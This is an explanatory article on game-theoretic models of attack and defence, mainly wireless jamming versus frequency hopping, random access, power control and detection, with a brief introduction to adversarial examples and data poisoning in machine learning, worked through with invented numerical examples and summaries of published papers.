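# Attack and defence as a game: adversarial machine learning and wireless jamming under incomplete information

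## What does it mean to treat attack and defence as a game?

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. Economists, biologists and political scientists have long used it. Engineers have more recently applied it to security, where a defence that works against today's attack may fail once the attacker studies it and adapts. *Game theoretical modelling of network/cybersecurity* (Iqbal, Gunn and colleagues, 2019) reviews such work on subjects ranging from cloud platforms to the sharing of threat information between organisations. The same approach suits two conflicts that seem quite different, one over radio channels and the other over machine-learning models.

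Jamming is the older conflict. A jammer is a transmitter meant to make other transmissions fail. Radio is an open medium, so anyone with a suitable device can transmit on a frequency that two other people are using, and encryption does not help if no readable message arrives. Zhang (2013), in *Optimal Strategies in Jamming Resistant Uncoordinated Frequency Hopping Systems*, distinguishes jammers that transmit constantly, those that send ordinary-looking packets to pass for a legitimate user, those that alternate between sleeping and transmitting, and reactive jammers, which start only when they detect activity on the channel. Reactive jammers worry engineers most because they do their damage while being the hardest to detect. The usual defence is frequency hopping, in which sender and receiver share a secret sequence of channels and switch through it together, ideally faster than the jammer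 can find them.

The newer conflict concerns classifiers, programs that learn from labelled examples to sort new inputs into classes such as spam and ordinary mail. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, divides the attacks by when they happen. Once a model is in use, an attacker can make an adversarial example, an input altered slightly so that the model misclassifies it. A well-known one is a stop sign that a vision system takes for a speed limit sign. During training, an attacker can poison a model by corrupting the data, or the updates that several parties contribute to a shared model. Vassilev and colleagues add that most defences are empirical, meaning that developers adopt them because they appear to work, and a new attack may defeat them.

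In both adversarial machine learning and wireless jamming, the difficulty is that the attacker adapts. Zhang criticises earlier anti-jamming schemes, in which the radio learns the jammer's habits and then optimises against them, because they assume that the jammer's strategy is fixed. If the jammer is also learning, the habits the radio has learned are already out of date. Treating the conflict as a game means looking for a strategy that still works after the other side has responded to it.

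### The vocabulary

Each player in a game has a set of actions and a payoff, which assigns a number to every combination of actions the players might choose. A player may be a person or a device that follows a rule set by its designer. The payoff might be the data delivered per second, the share of inputs that a classifier gets wrong, or either of these minus a penalty for effort.

A best response is the strategy that gives a player the highest payoff against a given strategy of the opponent. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which each is a best response to the others, so no player gains by changing its own strategy alone. In symbols, player *i* plays s_i, the others play s_−i, and U_i(s_i, s_−i) ≥ U_i(t, s_−i) for every alternative *t* open to player *i*. An equilibrium need not be good for any player. In the Prisoners' Dilemma, as Iqbal and colleagues set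 it out, two suspects get 3 each if both keep silent and 1 each if both confess, while a lone confessor gets 5 and the silent partner gets 0. Confessing is the best response whatever the other does, so in equilibrium both confess and each gets 1.

Many games have no equilibrium in which each player always plays one action. Players can then use mixed strategies, which pick among actions at random with fixed probabilities. John Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one equilibrium if players can use mixed strategies.

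A game is zero-sum if one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. Pure sabotage fits this description well, since each packet that gets through is a gain for the transmitter and an equal loss for the jammer. In such a game, a cautious player can choose the strategy with the best worst-case result, which is called its security strategy. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that in a finite two-player zero-sum game, the most that one side can guarantee itself equals the least to which the other side can hold it. This amount is the value of the game, and a pair of security strategies, one for each player, is a Nash equilibrium.

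These definitions have the players choose without seeing each other's choices. In a Stackelberg game, one player, the leader, commits first, and the other, the follower, observes the choice and responds. Heinrich von Stackelberg used the idea in 1934 for a dominant firm and its rival. The leader works out the follower's best response to each of its options, then picks the option that leaves it best off after that response. A company that releases a classifier which attackers can probe is in much the same position as the leader.

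Iqbal and colleagues warn that equilibrium analysis assumes every player knows the structure of the game and all the possible moves, and that some of the worst security failures come from moves nobody had anticipated.

### Two channels and a jammer

In an invented example, a transmitter can use channel A, which carries 2 units of data per time slot, or channel B, which carries 1. The receiver always knows which channel to listen to. A jammer can block one channel per slot, and any transmission on that channel fails. The transmitter and jammer choose without knowing each other's choice. The table shows the transmitter's payoff, and the jammer's payoff is the negative of that number.

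| | Jammer blocks A | Jammer blocks B |
|---|---|---|
| Transmitter uses A | 0 | 2 |
| Transmitter uses B | 1 | 0 |

No pair of fixed choices is stable. If the transmitter always uses A, the jammer blocks A. The transmitter then does better by switching to B, the jammer follows, and A becomes the better choice again. Both sides therefore have to mix, choosing between A and B at random.

Let *p* be the probability that the transmitter uses A. If the jammer blocks A, an average of 1 − p gets through on B. If the jammer blocks B, an average of 2p gets through on A. The transmitter is therefore guaranteed an average of at least the smaller of 1 − p and 2p. Since 1 − p falls as *p* rises and 2p grows, the smaller is greatest when they are equal. Solving 2p = 1 − p gives p = 1/3 and a guaranteed average of 2/3 of a unit per slot.

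Now let *q* be the probability that the jammer blocks A. A transmission on A delivers 2(1 − q) on average, and one on B delivers q. The jammer wants to make the larger of these as small as possible, which again happens when they are equal. Setting 2(1 − q) = q gives q = 2/3, and the transmitter can then get no more than 2/3 on average whatever it does. This maximum equals the minimum the transmitter can guarantee itself, so the value of the game is 2/3, and neither side gains by changing its probabilities while the other's stay fixed.

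The transmitter uses the better channel only one third of the time because it is also the better target. If the transmitter split its time evenly, the jammer would always block A and only the B half would get through, for an average of 1/2. A transmission on A carries twice as much as one on B, so the transmitter has to use A half as often as B before the jammer has no reason to prefer either channel. Improving A makes the transmitter use it even less. If A carried 10 units, the transmitter would use it one slot in eleven, and the value would rise only from 0.67 to 0.91. However good A became, the value would stay below 1, the rate of channel B. A very poor third channel, carrying half a unit, would go unused even if the jammer never blocked it, because the transmitter already gets 2/3 of a unit without it.

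Zhang finds the same pattern with any number of channels: the better the channel, the more often the jammer blocks it and the less often the legitimate users go there, and neither side uses channels below a certain quality. In Zhang's setting, the sender and receiver share no secret, so each hops independently, and a packet arrives only when they meet on an unblocked channel. Both use each channel in proportion to one over the square root of its rate. For the two channels above, that means using A about 41% of the time, with a throughput of roughly 0.34. This is not a Nash equilibrium, although Zhang calls it one. The jammer still blocks A two thirds of the time, and against that jammer a sender and receiver who both stayed on A would meet in every slot and deliver 2/3. At least with two channels, the hopping probabilities are a security strategy, meaning that no jammer can push the pair's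 throughput below 0.34. That guarantee is about half of what a shared secret allows, because two parties who draw their channels separately cannot randomise together, as von Neumann's theorem requires.

In the original example, the transmitter can safely announce its probabilities. A jammer who knows that the transmitter picks A one time in three still cannot push the transmitter's average payoff below 2/3, and Zhang makes the same point about a jammer who has learned the hopping strategy. So the transmitter loses nothing by being the leader in a Stackelberg game, provided that it commits to the probabilities and keeps each draw hidden. A reactive jammer fast enough to see each draw would reduce the transmitter's payoff to zero.

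The example leaves out the power used to transmit and to jam. If each side's payoff includes a penalty for the power it uses, the jammer's gain no longer equals the transmitter's loss, so the game is no longer zero-sum.

### When the players do not know the game

Both sides in the example know the whole table. A real radio may be unable to tell whether interference comes from a jammer or a careless neighbour, and a jammer may not know which channel is the good one. Game theorists say a game has incomplete information when some player does not know another's aims, costs, capabilities or private state.

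Incomplete information differs from imperfect information, where a player knows the rules and the payoffs but has not seen a move. The jammer above has imperfect information because it knows the rates but does not see which channel the transmitter has picked. If it did not know the rates, its information would also be incomplete. Ohio State University's lecture notes *Bayesian Games* make the same distinction between doubt about payoffs and doubt about earlier actions.

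In *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, Harsanyi (1967) explained why games with incomplete information had long been hard to analyse. When two players do not know each other's payoffs, the first player's best choice depends on what it believes about the second's payoffs. It also depends on what it believes the second believes about the first's payoffs, on what it believes the second believes about the first's beliefs, and so on without end. Each level of belief after the first is a probability distribution over the distributions at the level below.

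Harsanyi solved this problem by converting the game into an equivalent one that theorists already knew how to analyse. Before anyone acts, a lottery run by "nature", meaning chance, settles all the private facts about each player. These facts make up the player's type, which covers both its payoffs and what it knows about the other players. Including that knowledge in the type stops the regress, because the lottery then settles beliefs too. Each player sees only its own type, but everyone knows the odds of the lottery. The players then choose their actions. They all know the rules of this new game but have not fully seen nature's move, so incomplete information has become imperfect information.

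The construction also covers a player's uncertainty about what an opponent can do, such as whether a jammer can block two channels at once. Harsanyi treats this as uncertainty about the jammer's payoffs, and therefore about its type, because a jammer that cannot block two channels behaves exactly like one that can but whose payoff for doing so is so low that it never would.

After the lottery, each player uses Bayes' rule and the known odds to work out its beliefs, which are the probabilities it assigns to the others' types given its own. A strategy is a plan that names an action, or a mixture of actions, for each type the player could have. A Bayesian Nash equilibrium is a set of such plans in which each type of each player responds best on average to the other players' plans, given its beliefs about their types. Wendner, in *Information Economics*, pictures this by treating every type as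 a separate player, with nature choosing which of them play, and looking for an ordinary Nash equilibrium among them.

In the two-channel example, suppose the other party is a jammer with probability 1/4 and otherwise a bystander that never interferes. The transmitter knows these odds but not which it faces. In equilibrium the transmitter always uses A, and the jammer, if there is one, always blocks A. The transmitter averages 1.5 units because A is open three times in four, and switching to B would bring it only 1. If the probability of a jammer rises to 3/4, the transmitter again uses A one third of the time, the jammer blocks A seven times in nine, and the transmitter's average falls to about 0.83. The equilibrium changes when the probability is one half, because the two channels then give the transmitter the same average if the jammer always blocks A.

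Harsanyi's equivalence holds only if all the players' beliefs could have come from a single lottery, although he also extended the theory to beliefs that could not. *Games with Incomplete Information Played by Risk-Revising Players* (Liu, 2026) describes the alternative, in which the modeller assigns each player's beliefs directly, without needing a common distribution behind them. It also shows that the standard theory depends on players caring only about their average payoff. For such players, a plan that is in equilibrium before the types are drawn remains so afterwards, but this can fail for players who give more weight to bad outcomes.

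A jammer and a radio that have never interacted have no obvious source for a shared set of odds, and using the wrong odds can cause a large loss in throughput. If the transmitter is set up on the assumption that a jammer is present with probability 1/4, and so always uses A, it delivers nothing when a jammer is in fact always present. Its security strategy, which uses A one third of the time, would still deliver an average of 2/3 of a unit. But if the 1/4 figure is right, the security strategy delivers only about 1.17 units on average, compared with 1.5 for always using A.

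## How do a transmitter and a jammer play when each knows the other's aims and costs?

A battery-powered radio uses energy to send every packet. A jammer also uses energy to transmit, and it risks being detected. Once the payoffs include energy use and the risk of detection, some results from the two-channel example no longer hold, even when each side knows the other's payoffs exactly.

### Random access with costs

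In random access, each node sharing a channel transmits in a time slot with some probability. In another invented example, one transmitter and one jammer use a single channel. The transmitter is backlogged, meaning it always has a packet waiting. In each slot it sends with probability *p*, and the jammer jams with probability *q*. Sending has a cost c_T and jamming a cost c_J, both between 0 and 1. A sent packet arrives if the jammer is silent in that slot. Each arrival adds 1 to the transmitter's payoff and subtracts 1 from the jammer's. The average payoffs per slot are p(1 − q) − c_T·p for the transmitter and −p(1 − q) − c_J·q for the jammer.

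As with two channels, one side can always gain by switching from any pair of fixed choices, so both must randomise. A player randomises only when its two options have the same expected payoff. If the jammer jams with probability q, sending brings 1 − q on average and costs c_T, while silence brings nothing, so the transmitter is indifferent when q = 1 − c_T. If the transmitter sends with probability p, jamming prevents p arrivals on average and costs c_J, so the jammer is indifferent when p = c_J. With c_T = 0.2 and c_J = 0.3, the transmitter sends 30% of the time, the jammer jams 80% of the time, and throughput is 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 packets per slot.

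Each side has to act with a probability that leaves the other indifferent between acting and staying idle, so that probability depends on the other's cost. If the cost of sending doubles to 0.4, the transmitter still sends 30% of the time, but the jammer cuts back to jamming 60% of the time, because less jamming is now enough to make sending unprofitable. Throughput doubles to 0.12, but the transmitter's payoff is still zero, since in both cases the packets that arrive are worth exactly the energy it spends. The jammer loses 0.3 per slot in both cases. It would lose the same by never jamming a transmitter that sends 30% of the time, but a transmitter that expected no jamming would send in every slot, and the jammer would lose 1 per slot.

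Sagduyu and Ephremides (2009), in *A game-theoretic analysis of denial of service attacks in wireless random access*, studied a richer game of this kind, in which several backlogged nodes share one receiver and each chooses its own probability of transmitting. Selfish nodes want high throughput with low energy use and delay. Malicious nodes have similar concerns but also want to block the selfish ones. The receiver can sometimes decode a packet even when another node transmits at the same time. Sagduyu and Ephremides derived the Nash equilibrium and compared it with what cooperating nodes would achieve.

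Delay and reception both matter in the invented game too. If every slot without an arrival costs the transmitter another 1, a success is worth 2 to it rather than 1. The jammer then has to jam 90% of the time to keep the transmitter indifferent between sending and waiting, and throughput halves from 0.06 to 0.03. If there is no delay cost but the receiver can decode one jammed packet in four, sending brings at least 0.25 even under constant jamming. Sending costs only 0.2, so the transmitter always sends. The jammer always jams, since each attempt costs 0.3 and stops 0.75 of a packet on average. Throughput is then 0.25, about four times the original 0.06.

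Selfish nodes can greatly reduce throughput even without a jammer. If two of them share the channel, each with a sending cost of 0.2, then in the symmetric equilibrium each sends 80% of the time. Together they deliver 0.32 packets per slot, and both get a payoff of zero. If they cooperated, each would send 40% of the time and they would deliver 0.48. Taking turns would deliver a packet in every slot. Sagduyu and Ephremides proposed a pricing scheme to improve selfish behaviour. Here, a fee of 0.4 per transmission would bring both nodes down to the cooperative 40%, though a jammer that ignores the protocol would presumably not pay it.

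All of this assumes that every node knows which others are malicious, that packets are always waiting, and that nobody misjudges a cost.

### Spreading power

Jamming can also weaken a signal without blocking it. Engineers measure signal quality by the SINR, the ratio of received signal power to the sum of noise and received jamming power. A channel's capacity, the highest rate at which it can carry data reliably, is log₂(1 + SINR) bits per second for each hertz of bandwidth. Each extra unit of signal power adds less capacity than the one before, and each extra unit of jamming power takes away less, so both sides have a reason to spread their power.

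Suppose a transmitter and a jammer each have 10 units of power to divide between two equally good channels with a noise level of 1. If both split their power evenly, the total capacity is about 1.75. Capacity would fall to 1.42 if only the transmitter put all its power on one channel, and rise to 3.13 if only the jammer did. Neither side gains by changing its split alone, so the even split is an equilibrium, and neither has to randomise.

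*Jamming in Fixed-Rate Wireless Systems with Power Constraints* (Amariucai and Wei, 2008) gives the equilibrium for a channel whose strength keeps changing, when both sides can see its current strength. When the channel is very weak, neither side transmits. When it is somewhat stronger, only the transmitter uses power, following a rule known as water-filling, which puts more power where noise is low relative to channel strength. Above a threshold, the jammer transmits too. The formulas imply that the transmitter's power is then a fixed multiple of the combined noise and jamming power, so both sides use more power as the channel improves. The better channel remains worth using here because jamming only lowers the rate, whereas in the two-channel hopping game a blocked transmission was lost entirely, so the transmitter avoided the better channel.

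Amariucai and Wei mainly studied links that must run at a fixed rate, such as video streams. A codeword, meaning a block of coded data, is lost if the capacity falls below that rate, and the transmitter and jammer compete over the share of codewords lost. If each side has a power limit on every codeword, then at equilibrium either every codeword arrives or none does. If the limit applies only on average, the transmitter can give up some codewords and send the rest with more power, and the jammer can likewise concentrate its power on some codewords. The result then depends on which side sees the other's choice. In general no equilibrium exists in fixed strategies, but Amariucai and Wei found a unique one in mixed strategies.

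Jia, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Uplink Anti-Jamming in LEO Mega-Constellations via Game-Theoretic Beamforming*, simulated a ground station that transmits to satellites in low Earth orbit (LEO) while a nearby jammer on the ground interferes. From several hundred kilometres up, one satellite can hardly distinguish their signals, so Jia and colleagues propose combining what several satellites receive, using laser links between them. The transmitter and the jammer each decide how to divide their power among directions, and the payoff is the capacity of the combined link. As in the two-channel power example, capacity has diminishing returns for both sides, which guarantees an equilibrium and means that the order of moves makes no difference. Jia and colleagues compute the equilibrium by alternating between the players. The transmitter responds to the current jamming by water-filling,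 the jammer shifts its power a small step in the direction that lowers capacity fastest, and the two steps repeat until nothing changes.

The simulations used the orbits of Starlink satellites. The listed settings give the jammer a hundred times the transmitter's power, although the text says ten times. When the jammer was a dish pointed at the nearest satellite, a transmitter that could use only that satellite got almost nothing through. With three satellites, capacity exceeded 7.5 bits per second per hertz in more than half of the cases, and with five it exceeded 11. But this dish never changes its aim, so these figures describe a good response to a fixed attack. A jammer with a steerable array like the transmitter's own, playing the equilibrium strategy, is a harder opponent. In one example, with the jammer 1 km away and one or three satellites in use, the jammer copied the transmitter's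 beam directions. With the jammer 7 km away and five satellites in use, capacity exceeded 1 bit per second per hertz in about 75% of cases, which is a usable link but far below the results against the dish.

### Jamming without being caught

A jammer that a network can find and remove has to consider the risk of detection as well as the next packet. *Optimal Jamming Attack Strategies and Network Defense Policies in Wireless Sensor Networks* (Li, Koutsopoulos and Poovendran, 2010) models a field of small sensors that share one channel by random access. All sensors transmit with the same probability, and the jammer chooses how often to jam. A monitoring node counts collisions, which also happen without a jammer whenever two neighbours send at once. When the count is suspiciously high, the monitor sends an alert from node to node out of the jammed area, and the attack ends once the alert gets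 out.

The monitor uses a sequential test devised by the statistician Abraham Wald. After each slot, it divides the probability of the outcome (collision or no collision) with a jammer by the probability without one, and adds the logarithm of the result to a running total. If the total rises above an upper threshold, the monitor declares an attack. If it falls below a lower threshold, the monitor declares that there is no attack. Otherwise, it observes another slot. Among all tests with the same error rates, this one needs the fewest observations on average.

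An example with invented figures, calculated from the formulas, shows why a jammer might attack less often. Suppose the monitor has three neighbours, each sending 10% of the time. Without a jammer, it sees a collision in 2.8% of slots. A jammer that attacks half the time raises this to about 15%, and with error rates of 2% the monitor needs about 27 slots on average to detect it. A jammer that attacks a tenth of the time raises the collision rate only to 5.2%, and detection takes about 430 slots. The second jammer adds a fifth as many collisions per slot but goes undetected about 16 times as long, so it causes about three times as many extra collisions before it is detected.

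Heavier jamming also delays the alert, which travels over the jammed channel, and a jammer that never paused would block it entirely. The total time until the attack ends therefore grows without limit as the jamming probability approaches zero or one. The jammer's battery rules out these extremes. If both sides know each other's probabilities and damage counts equally whenever it happens, the jammer's best choice is the lowest jamming probability its energy allows, a mild attack over a long time. If the network's data go stale quickly, late damage is worth little, and a jammer that has to reach a certain level of damage may instead need the highest probability its energy allows. The network looks for the sending probability that ends the attack soonest. If the sensors rarely send, the monitor has almost no collisions to observe, and if they send too often, their own collisions hide the jammer's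 and delay the alert.

Li and colleagues did not solve for a Nash equilibrium. When neither side knows the other's probability, each prepares for the worst case, as with a security strategy. In their numerical example the jammer then jams 87% of the time, the sensors each send 2.6% of the time, and the attack lasts 1,206 slots. Each side would gain from knowing what the other was doing:

| What the two sides know | Jamming probability | Sending probability | Length of attack (slots) |
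|---|---|---|---|
| Neither knows the other's probability | 0.87 | 0.026 | 1,206 |
| Jammer knows the network's | 0.828 | 0.026 | 1,506 |
| Network knows the jammer's | 0.87 | 0.124 | 414 |

Knowledge of its opponent helps the network far more than it helps the jammer. The network cuts the attack by about two thirds, while the jammer prolongs it by a quarter. The jammer's worst-case calculation gave a minimum of 1,137 slots, but the attack lasted only 414. Li and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to the different energy and damage limits under which the two sides solve their problems. The jammer's guarantee is therefore weak, because it holds only against opponents bound by the jammer's own constraints.

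Detection speed also depends on which node is the monitor. Unless the sending probability is very low, a node with only one neighbour detects jamming soonest, because it rarely observes collisions that jamming didn't cause.

### Hopping and changing rate together

A radio that can change channel can usually change its transmission rate too. A slower rate carries less data but survives more interference. Hanawal, Abdel-Rahman and Krunz, in *Joint Adaptation of Frequency Hopping and Transmission Rate for Anti-jamming Wireless Systems*, argue that neither hopping between channels nor adapting the rate is enough alone. On a single channel, a jammer with enough average power can force the transmitter down to its lowest rate by varying its jamming strength at random. Hopping wastes time because the radio has to settle on each new channel, which takes about 7.6 milliseconds on one chipset.

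Their jammer sweeps through the channels in random order and listens for the receiver's replies. If it hears that a packet arrived on a channel it is attacking, it stays there with all its power. If it hears that a packet failed, it expects the transmitter to leave and starts a new sweep. Its average power is limited, and it chooses at random among several power levels. The transmitter and receiver follow a secret channel sequence. After each slot, the transmitter decides whether to stay or hop and at what rate to send.

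Hanawal and colleagues model this as a zero-sum Markov game, played over many time slots, in which the situation changes by chance with odds that depend on both players' actions. The situation is either "jammed" or the number of slots in a row that the transmitter has succeeded on its current channel. The transmitter's payoff in each slot is its rate if the packet arrives, minus one penalty if the jammer succeeds and another if the transmitter hops to a new channel. Later slots count somewhat less than earlier ones.

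The longer the transmitter stays on a channel, the greater its risk of meeting the jammer. In the model, with six channels and a jammer that attacks one at a time, the chance of meeting the jammer in the next slot is 2 in 6 after one success and 4 in 6 after three, compared with 1 in 5 for hopping. The transmitter's best policy is therefore to stay for a certain number of slots, lowering its rate as it does, and then hop. In one example with three rates, it sends the first packet at the top rate, the next two at the middle rate and the fourth at the lowest, then hops. It stays longer when the hopping cost is higher or there are more channels, and leaves sooner when the loss from being jammed is greater.

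Hanawal and colleagues also conclude that the transmitter need not randomise at equilibrium because it has a deterministic best response to any fixed jamming strategy, but this does not follow. In the two-channel game, always using channel A is a best response to the jammer's equilibrium strategy, but it is not an equilibrium strategy, since the jammer would then always block A. The argument supports the stay-then-hop rule only as a best response to a jammer whose power probabilities are known.

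The combined method was simulated with the eight rates of the Wi-Fi standard 802.11a, which run from 6 to 54 megabits per second. Its throughput was about 15 times that of a scheme that hops but keeps its rate fixed when there were three channels, and 1.37 times when there were six. The large ratios depend on a high penalty for hopping. The default penalty was 50 megabits per second, almost the top rate, and with few channels the fixed-rate schemes had very little throughput. With a penalty of only 6, all the schemes hopped in every slot and had their best throughput.

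### When the transmitter moves first

The order of moves made no difference in the satellite game, which is zero-sum, but moving first can be an advantage when payoffs include costs. In the random-access example, the transmitter's equilibrium payoff is zero. If it instead commits publicly to sending slightly less than 30% of the time, jamming costs 0.3 and prevents an expected loss of slightly less than 0.3, so the jammer stops. Packets then arrive nearly 30% of the time, and the transmitter's payoff rises to about 0.24. This works only if the transmitter knows the jammer's cost, and it fails against a reactive jammer that senses each packet. That jammer would jam every packet, because each jam would cost 0.3 and stop a certain arrival worth 1.

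Tang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Active RIS-Aided Anti-Jamming Wireless Communications*, built a Stackelberg game with the transmitter as leader, because a jammer must detect a signal before it can adapt to it. The legitimate side also controls an active reconfigurable intelligent surface (RIS), a panel of small elements that amplify radio waves and reflect them with an adjustable delay, which can strengthen the wanted signal at the receiver and weaken the jamming. The transmitter's payoff rises with the signal-to-interference-plus-noise ratio (SINR) and the jammer's falls with it, and each side's payoff includes a penalty for the power it uses.

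Tang and colleagues solve the game backwards, starting with the jammer's response. For any choice by the leader, the jammer aims its beam to do the most harm at the receiver and then sets its power, for which they derive a formula. The jammer's power rises with the square root of the transmitter's unless the jammer reaches its power limit or stops jamming. The leader accounts for this response as it adjusts its power, its beams and the surface in turn until its payoff stops improving.

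A simplified, invented example, without the surface or any power limits, shows how leading changes the outcome. Noise is 1, each unit of power costs either side 0.1, and all power reaches the receiver. If both sides choose at the same time, the transmitter uses 10 units at equilibrium and the jammer uses 9. The SINR is 1, and the transmitter's payoff is zero because its power costs as much as the signal is worth. If the transmitter leads, it chooses 2.5 units and the jammer responds with 4. The SINR falls to 0.5, but the transmitter's payoff rises to 0.25. The jammer's payoff also improves, from −1.9 to −0.9, because it uses less power and faces a weaker signal. Leading helps the transmitter because it accounts for the extra jamming that a stronger signal attracts.

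In the simulations by Tang and colleagues, the transmitter used more power when jamming had a higher cost, and less when its own power did, as this reasoning predicts. Its payoff was higher with the amplifying surface than with a passive surface or none. The results do not show an advantage from moving first, although Tang and colleagues say they confirm it. The simulations compare different surfaces and a jammer fixed at full power, but showing that advantage would require a comparison with the same game played with simultaneous moves, which they do not include.

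Whether to model the transmitter as leader depends on what the jammer can observe. Amariucai and Wei consider the transmitter-first version more realistic for their fixed-rate links, since a jammer can listen for the transmitter and measure its power. Moving first hurts the transmitter in this version because the jammer sees which codewords it has chosen to send and can adapt to them, so the result is a pessimistic estimate. A transmitter that announces only its probabilities, or a power level it will keep to, is better off.

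Tang and colleagues call their result conservative because they assume that both sides know every radio channel perfectly. The assumption is conservative about the jammer's knowledge, but it also requires the leader to know the channels from the jammer to the surface and the receiver, which few jammers would help to measure. Jia and colleagues rely on the same kind of knowledge. They suggest that a jammer strong enough to matter may also be strong enough to be measured, and they leave the case where the transmitter has to estimate its channel to future work.

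## What changes when a node does not know whom it faces?

A radio seldom knows as much about its opponent as the players in the last section did. It may not know the jammer's cost of jamming, how strong the jamming signal is at the receiver, or whether there is a jammer at all. A Bayesian game assigns probabilities to the possible values of each unknown. In a one-shot game, the players act once on their initial beliefs and cannot revise them by watching each other.

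### A jammer that may not be there

The invented random-access example again has a sending cost of 0.2 and a jamming cost of 0.3. The transmitter now believes that a jammer is present with probability *f* and that the channel is otherwise free. Any jammer also knows *f*.

If the transmitter always sends, a jammer that is present does best to jam every slot. Sending then succeeds with probability 1 − *f* and reduces the transmitter's payoff by 0.2, so it is worthwhile as long as *f* is below 0.8. Below that level, the transmitter always sends and the jammer always jams, so neither side needs to randomise.

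At f = 0.5 the transmitter's average payoff is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.30. If it knew whether a jammer was present, it would get 0.8 on a free channel and zero against a jammer, averaging 0.40. The 0.10 difference comes entirely from the slots with a jammer, where the uninformed transmitter loses 0.2 by sending a packet that cannot arrive. Not knowing therefore lowers its average payoff by 0.2f, which reaches 0.16 at f = 0.8.

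When f, the transmitter's probability of facing a jammer, is above 0.8, the transmitter sends 30% of the time, as it would if it were certain it faced one. The jammer jams with probability 0.8/f, so the transmitter still expects jamming in 80% of slots, and its payoff is zero. At f = 0.9, there is no jammer one time in ten, but the transmitter does not benefit because it cannot tell when.

With these payoffs the jammer gains nothing by hiding, because it loses 0.3 per slot whether or not the transmitter knows about it. A jammer that also valued the energy the transmitter wastes would gain by hiding whenever *f* is below 0.8, because a transmitter that knew about it would send much less.

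Altman, Avrachenkov and Garnaev (2010), in *Jamming game with incomplete information about the jammer*, studied the same uncertainty for a user who divides power among several channels. In one version, the user knows only the probability that a jammer is present. In the other, the user knows the two possible values of the jammer's total power and the probability of each. According to the abstract, both versions have equilibria that can be written as explicit formulas.

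In another invented example, a user divides its power between two channels without knowing whether a jammer is present. Each unit of power gives a signal strength of 3 on one channel and 2 on the other. Noise is 1 on both, and the jammer, if present, has 4 units of power. The user wants to maximize its total SINR. While the probability of a jammer is below 5/12, the user puts all its power on the stronger channel, which gives the higher SINR on average even if the jammer, when present, puts all its power there. Just above 5/12, the user moves about 6% of its power to the other channel, and it moves 40% if the jammer is certain to be present.

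### Selfish or malicious

In the random-access game of Sagduyu and Ephremides, every node knows which of the others are malicious. Sagduyu, Berry and Ephremides (2010) dropped that assumption in *MAC games for distributed wireless network security with incomplete information*. (MAC stands for medium access control, the rules by which nodes share a channel.) Each transmitter is either selfish or malicious, and knows the others' types only as probabilities. Its payoff combines a reward that depends on throughput with a penalty for energy use. Sagduyu and colleagues derive the Bayesian Nash equilibrium both for nodes that transmit continuously and choose their power, and for nodes that choose a probability of transmitting.

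The abstract makes the surprising claim that, under some conditions, throughput rises as uncertainty about types increases. *Game Theory Meets Network Security and Privacy*, a survey by Manshaei, Zhu and colleagues (2013), notes that a malicious node has no incentive to jam another malicious node. This helps to explain the claim, because a malicious node that cannot tell the two types apart may waste its jamming on another one.

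Another invented example, with two nodes, shows how this can work. Each node is malicious with the same probability and selfish otherwise, independently of the other. A selfish node loses 0.2 when it sends, and its packet arrives if the other node is silent. A malicious node loses 0.3 when it jams and 1 for each packet that a selfish node gets through. The table gives the equilibrium in which both nodes follow the same plan. The last two columns show a selfish node's throughput, in packets per slot, when types are hidden and when both nodes know them.

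| Probability that a node is malicious | Selfish node sends | Malicious node jams | Throughput, types hidden | Throughput, types known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | – | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 0.25 | 73% | 100% | 0.147 | 0.135 |
| 0.5 | 60% | 100% | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| 0.6 | 75% | 83% | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| 0.8 | 100% | 0% | 0.80 | 0.08 |

In every row but the last, a packet gets through one time in five, because at that success rate a node does equally well by sending or staying silent. Throughput therefore depends only on how often the selfish node sends. If it knows the other node's type, it sends 80% of the time against another selfish node and 30% against a jammer, which averages 55% when both are equally likely. If it does not know the type, it sends 60% of the time.

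In the last row, the probability that a malicious node faces a selfish one is only 0.2. Jamming would stop at most 0.2 packets per slot on average and cost 0.3, so the malicious node does not jam. Selfish nodes then send in every slot, and their packets fail only when the other node is also selfish.

Hidden types raised throughput here, but in the earlier example a hidden jammer lowered it from 0.53 packets per slot to 0.50 at f = 0.5. In that example, the alternative to a jammer was an empty channel, which the transmitter could have used without losses if it had known there was no jammer. Here the alternative is a competitor that also wants the channel, so learning that there is no jammer is worth little. The malicious node is also unsure whom it faces, whereas the earlier jammer knew whom it was jamming.

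The selfish node does not always gain from higher throughput. Its average payoff is zero in every row but the last, whether types are hidden or known. In the last row its payoff is 0.6, and it benefits from types being hidden.

According to Manshaei and colleagues, Sagduyu and colleagues found conditions under which a selfish node should conceal or reveal its type to improve its own performance, and under which a malicious node should do so to reduce the system's. In the last case, with a probability of 0.8, a selfish node that proved itself selfish would become a sure target for any malicious neighbour, and its payoff would fall from 0.6 to zero.

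*Jamming games in wireless networks with incomplete information* (Sagduyu, Berry and Ephremides, 2011) extended the list of things that users may not know to include the traffic, the channels, and other users' costs and rewards. When traffic is unknown, a jammer may attack a transmitter that has nothing to send. According to the abstract, the article's examples illustrate "the performance loss of jamming attacks with increasing network uncertainty". The phrase is ambiguous, but it probably means that attacks do less damage when the players know less. The example with a hidden jammer shows that this cannot hold for every kind of uncertainty.

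### When costs are private too

So far each node has known what sending or jamming costs the others. If costs are private as well, a node no longer needs to randomise. It can transmit if its own cost is below some threshold and stay silent otherwise. The other nodes cannot see that cost, so its behaviour looks random to them. Sagduyu and colleagues give equilibrium thresholds for nodes that know neither the types nor the costs of the others. In *Random access games*, Inaltekin and Wicker had analysed sensors that were all selfish but unsure of one another's payoffs, and had also looked for equilibria without randomisation.

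Suppose, in the two-node example, that each node's cost is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If the nodes know each other to be selfish, each sends when its cost is below a threshold *s*. Each therefore sends with probability *s*, and a packet succeeds with probability 1 − *s*. A node whose cost is exactly *s* must be indifferent between sending and not sending, so *s* = 1 − *s*, which gives a threshold of one half. Each node's throughput is *s*(1 − *s*) = 0.25.

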